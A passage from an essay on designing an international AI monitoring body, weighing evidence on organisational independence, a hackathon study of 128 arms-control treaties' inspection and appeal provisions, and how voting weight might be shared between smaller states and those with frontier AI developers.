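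Organisations that were more independent in practice performed better, but formal independence offered little protection. Lall attributes independence in practice either to close working alliances with charities, companies or other international bodies, which will defend the organisation, or to work so technical that governments struggle to supervise it.

Organisations with similar rules can get different results. The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization both work on hunger, have almost every state as a member and had about 4,000 full-time staff. Of the fifty organisations that Lall ranked, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest rating and the Food and Agriculture Organization the fifth-lowest.

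Bustani's case fits this. The chemical weapons treaty forbade him to take instructions from any government, but that didn't prevent his removal. The evidence may not apply fully to an AI monitor, though. Many of the organisations Lall studied distribute food, vaccines or loans, so they have grateful partners all over the world, while an inspectorate has fewer. Governments may also interfere less with an organisation because it is doing well, which would produce the same correlation. If an AI monitor's work is too technical for its members to supervise, they can't easily tell when it is wrong. Independence from governments therefore makes the auditors and the appeal panel more important.

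The most likely allies of an AI monitor are national institutes, academic researchers and countries that have no other way to learn about frontier models. The monitor would be wise to involve them in its work early, before its first dispute with a large member.

### What 128 treaties can show

Countries under inspection may care more about their right to challenge findings than about the director's independence. In 2026 a team at Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* studied 128 arms-control agreements from an Uppsala University database. It coded them for access (the power to inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding).

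Agreements that gave inspectors more access generally imposed heavier burdens too, but recourse increased less than either. Agreements between two states tended to have strong inspections and heavy obligations, while those with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection. The team worries that an "IAEA for AI" would give most countries a seat and a way to file complaints, while a few kept the power to inspect and to define a violation.

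Part of this correlation is close to true by definition. Having to admit inspectors is itself a burden on a state, so the two scores were likely to rise together. Wan and colleagues, who used the same 128 agreements, found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. If these roughly fifty agreements score low on everything, that alone would produce some correlation.

The comparison between small and large agreements also depends on what counts as strong access. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. International bodies ran only 21% of the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. Their inspectors could cover wider areas, while states inspecting each other got a closer look at particular items. Neither kind of access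 is simply weaker, because a wide search would suit finding hidden data centres and a close look would suit a dispute over one training run.

The team acknowledges the biggest limitation, which is that coding can record that a treaty contains an inspection clause but not which states the clause applies to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild in the data, although it obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The team therefore added two questions, which it answered from history: whether states had really consented to a regime, and whether they could realistically leave it. These seem like the right questions, but another team could easily answer them differently.

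The hackathon lasted three days, which left little time for a second person to code the same treaties and compare the results. Some forms of recourse also aren't in the treaties, such as Bustani's, which came from another organisation's tribunal. The study is reasonable evidence that negotiators have given more thought to inspections than to appeals. It can't show whether treaties with better appeals lasted longer or caught more violations, which a designer would most like to know.

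### Smaller states and leading states

Smaller states have a strong claim to more than a seat, because a failure in a Californian model can harm people in Veldia, who have no vote in California. In *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026), Partnership on AI criticises companies in the Global North for usually treating developing countries as mere users of AI rather than equal partners in its development. A monitor that exempted the leading states' firms would make this inequality worse.

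Unequal rules can also be unstable. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers still exempted it from their usual trade restrictions. Other countries could reasonably conclude that they would gain more respect by building up their capability than by complying. The hackathon team adds that copying India would be a mistake in AI, because a country that builds its own frontier model is still exposed to everyone else's. That may be right about safety, but a government that wants status or military power may build one anyway.

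The leading states' case for extra weight is mainly practical. Without them there is almost nothing to inspect. Their firms would be handing over valuable secrets. They or their firms would pay most of the bills, and employ most of the people who understand the technology. Under equal voting, states with no developers could order any number of inspections at no cost to themselves, and some might do so as a favour to a rival power. Trager and colleagues accept that giving certain states more influence can be worth a loss of fairness if those states would otherwise stay out.

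This kind of bargain doesn't always last. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and has since left again, but the agreement stayed weak for everyone else. Founders of an AI monitor could require that a state lose any extra votes if it stops paying or refuses an inspection.

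Leading states could also have more weight on some questions than on others. It seems fair for the largest contributors to have more say over the budget, and for states with frontier developers to have more say over how inspectors handle secrets. But neither contributing more nor having frontier developers is a good reason to let a state decide whether inspectors may examine its own firms. Any three members might have the right to demand an inquiry into a firm, with its home state unable to vote on it. If criminals used a foreign model to shut down Veldia's hospitals, Veldia would then need only two other members to agree before the monitor had to investigate, and it would receive the same conclusions as the firm's home state.
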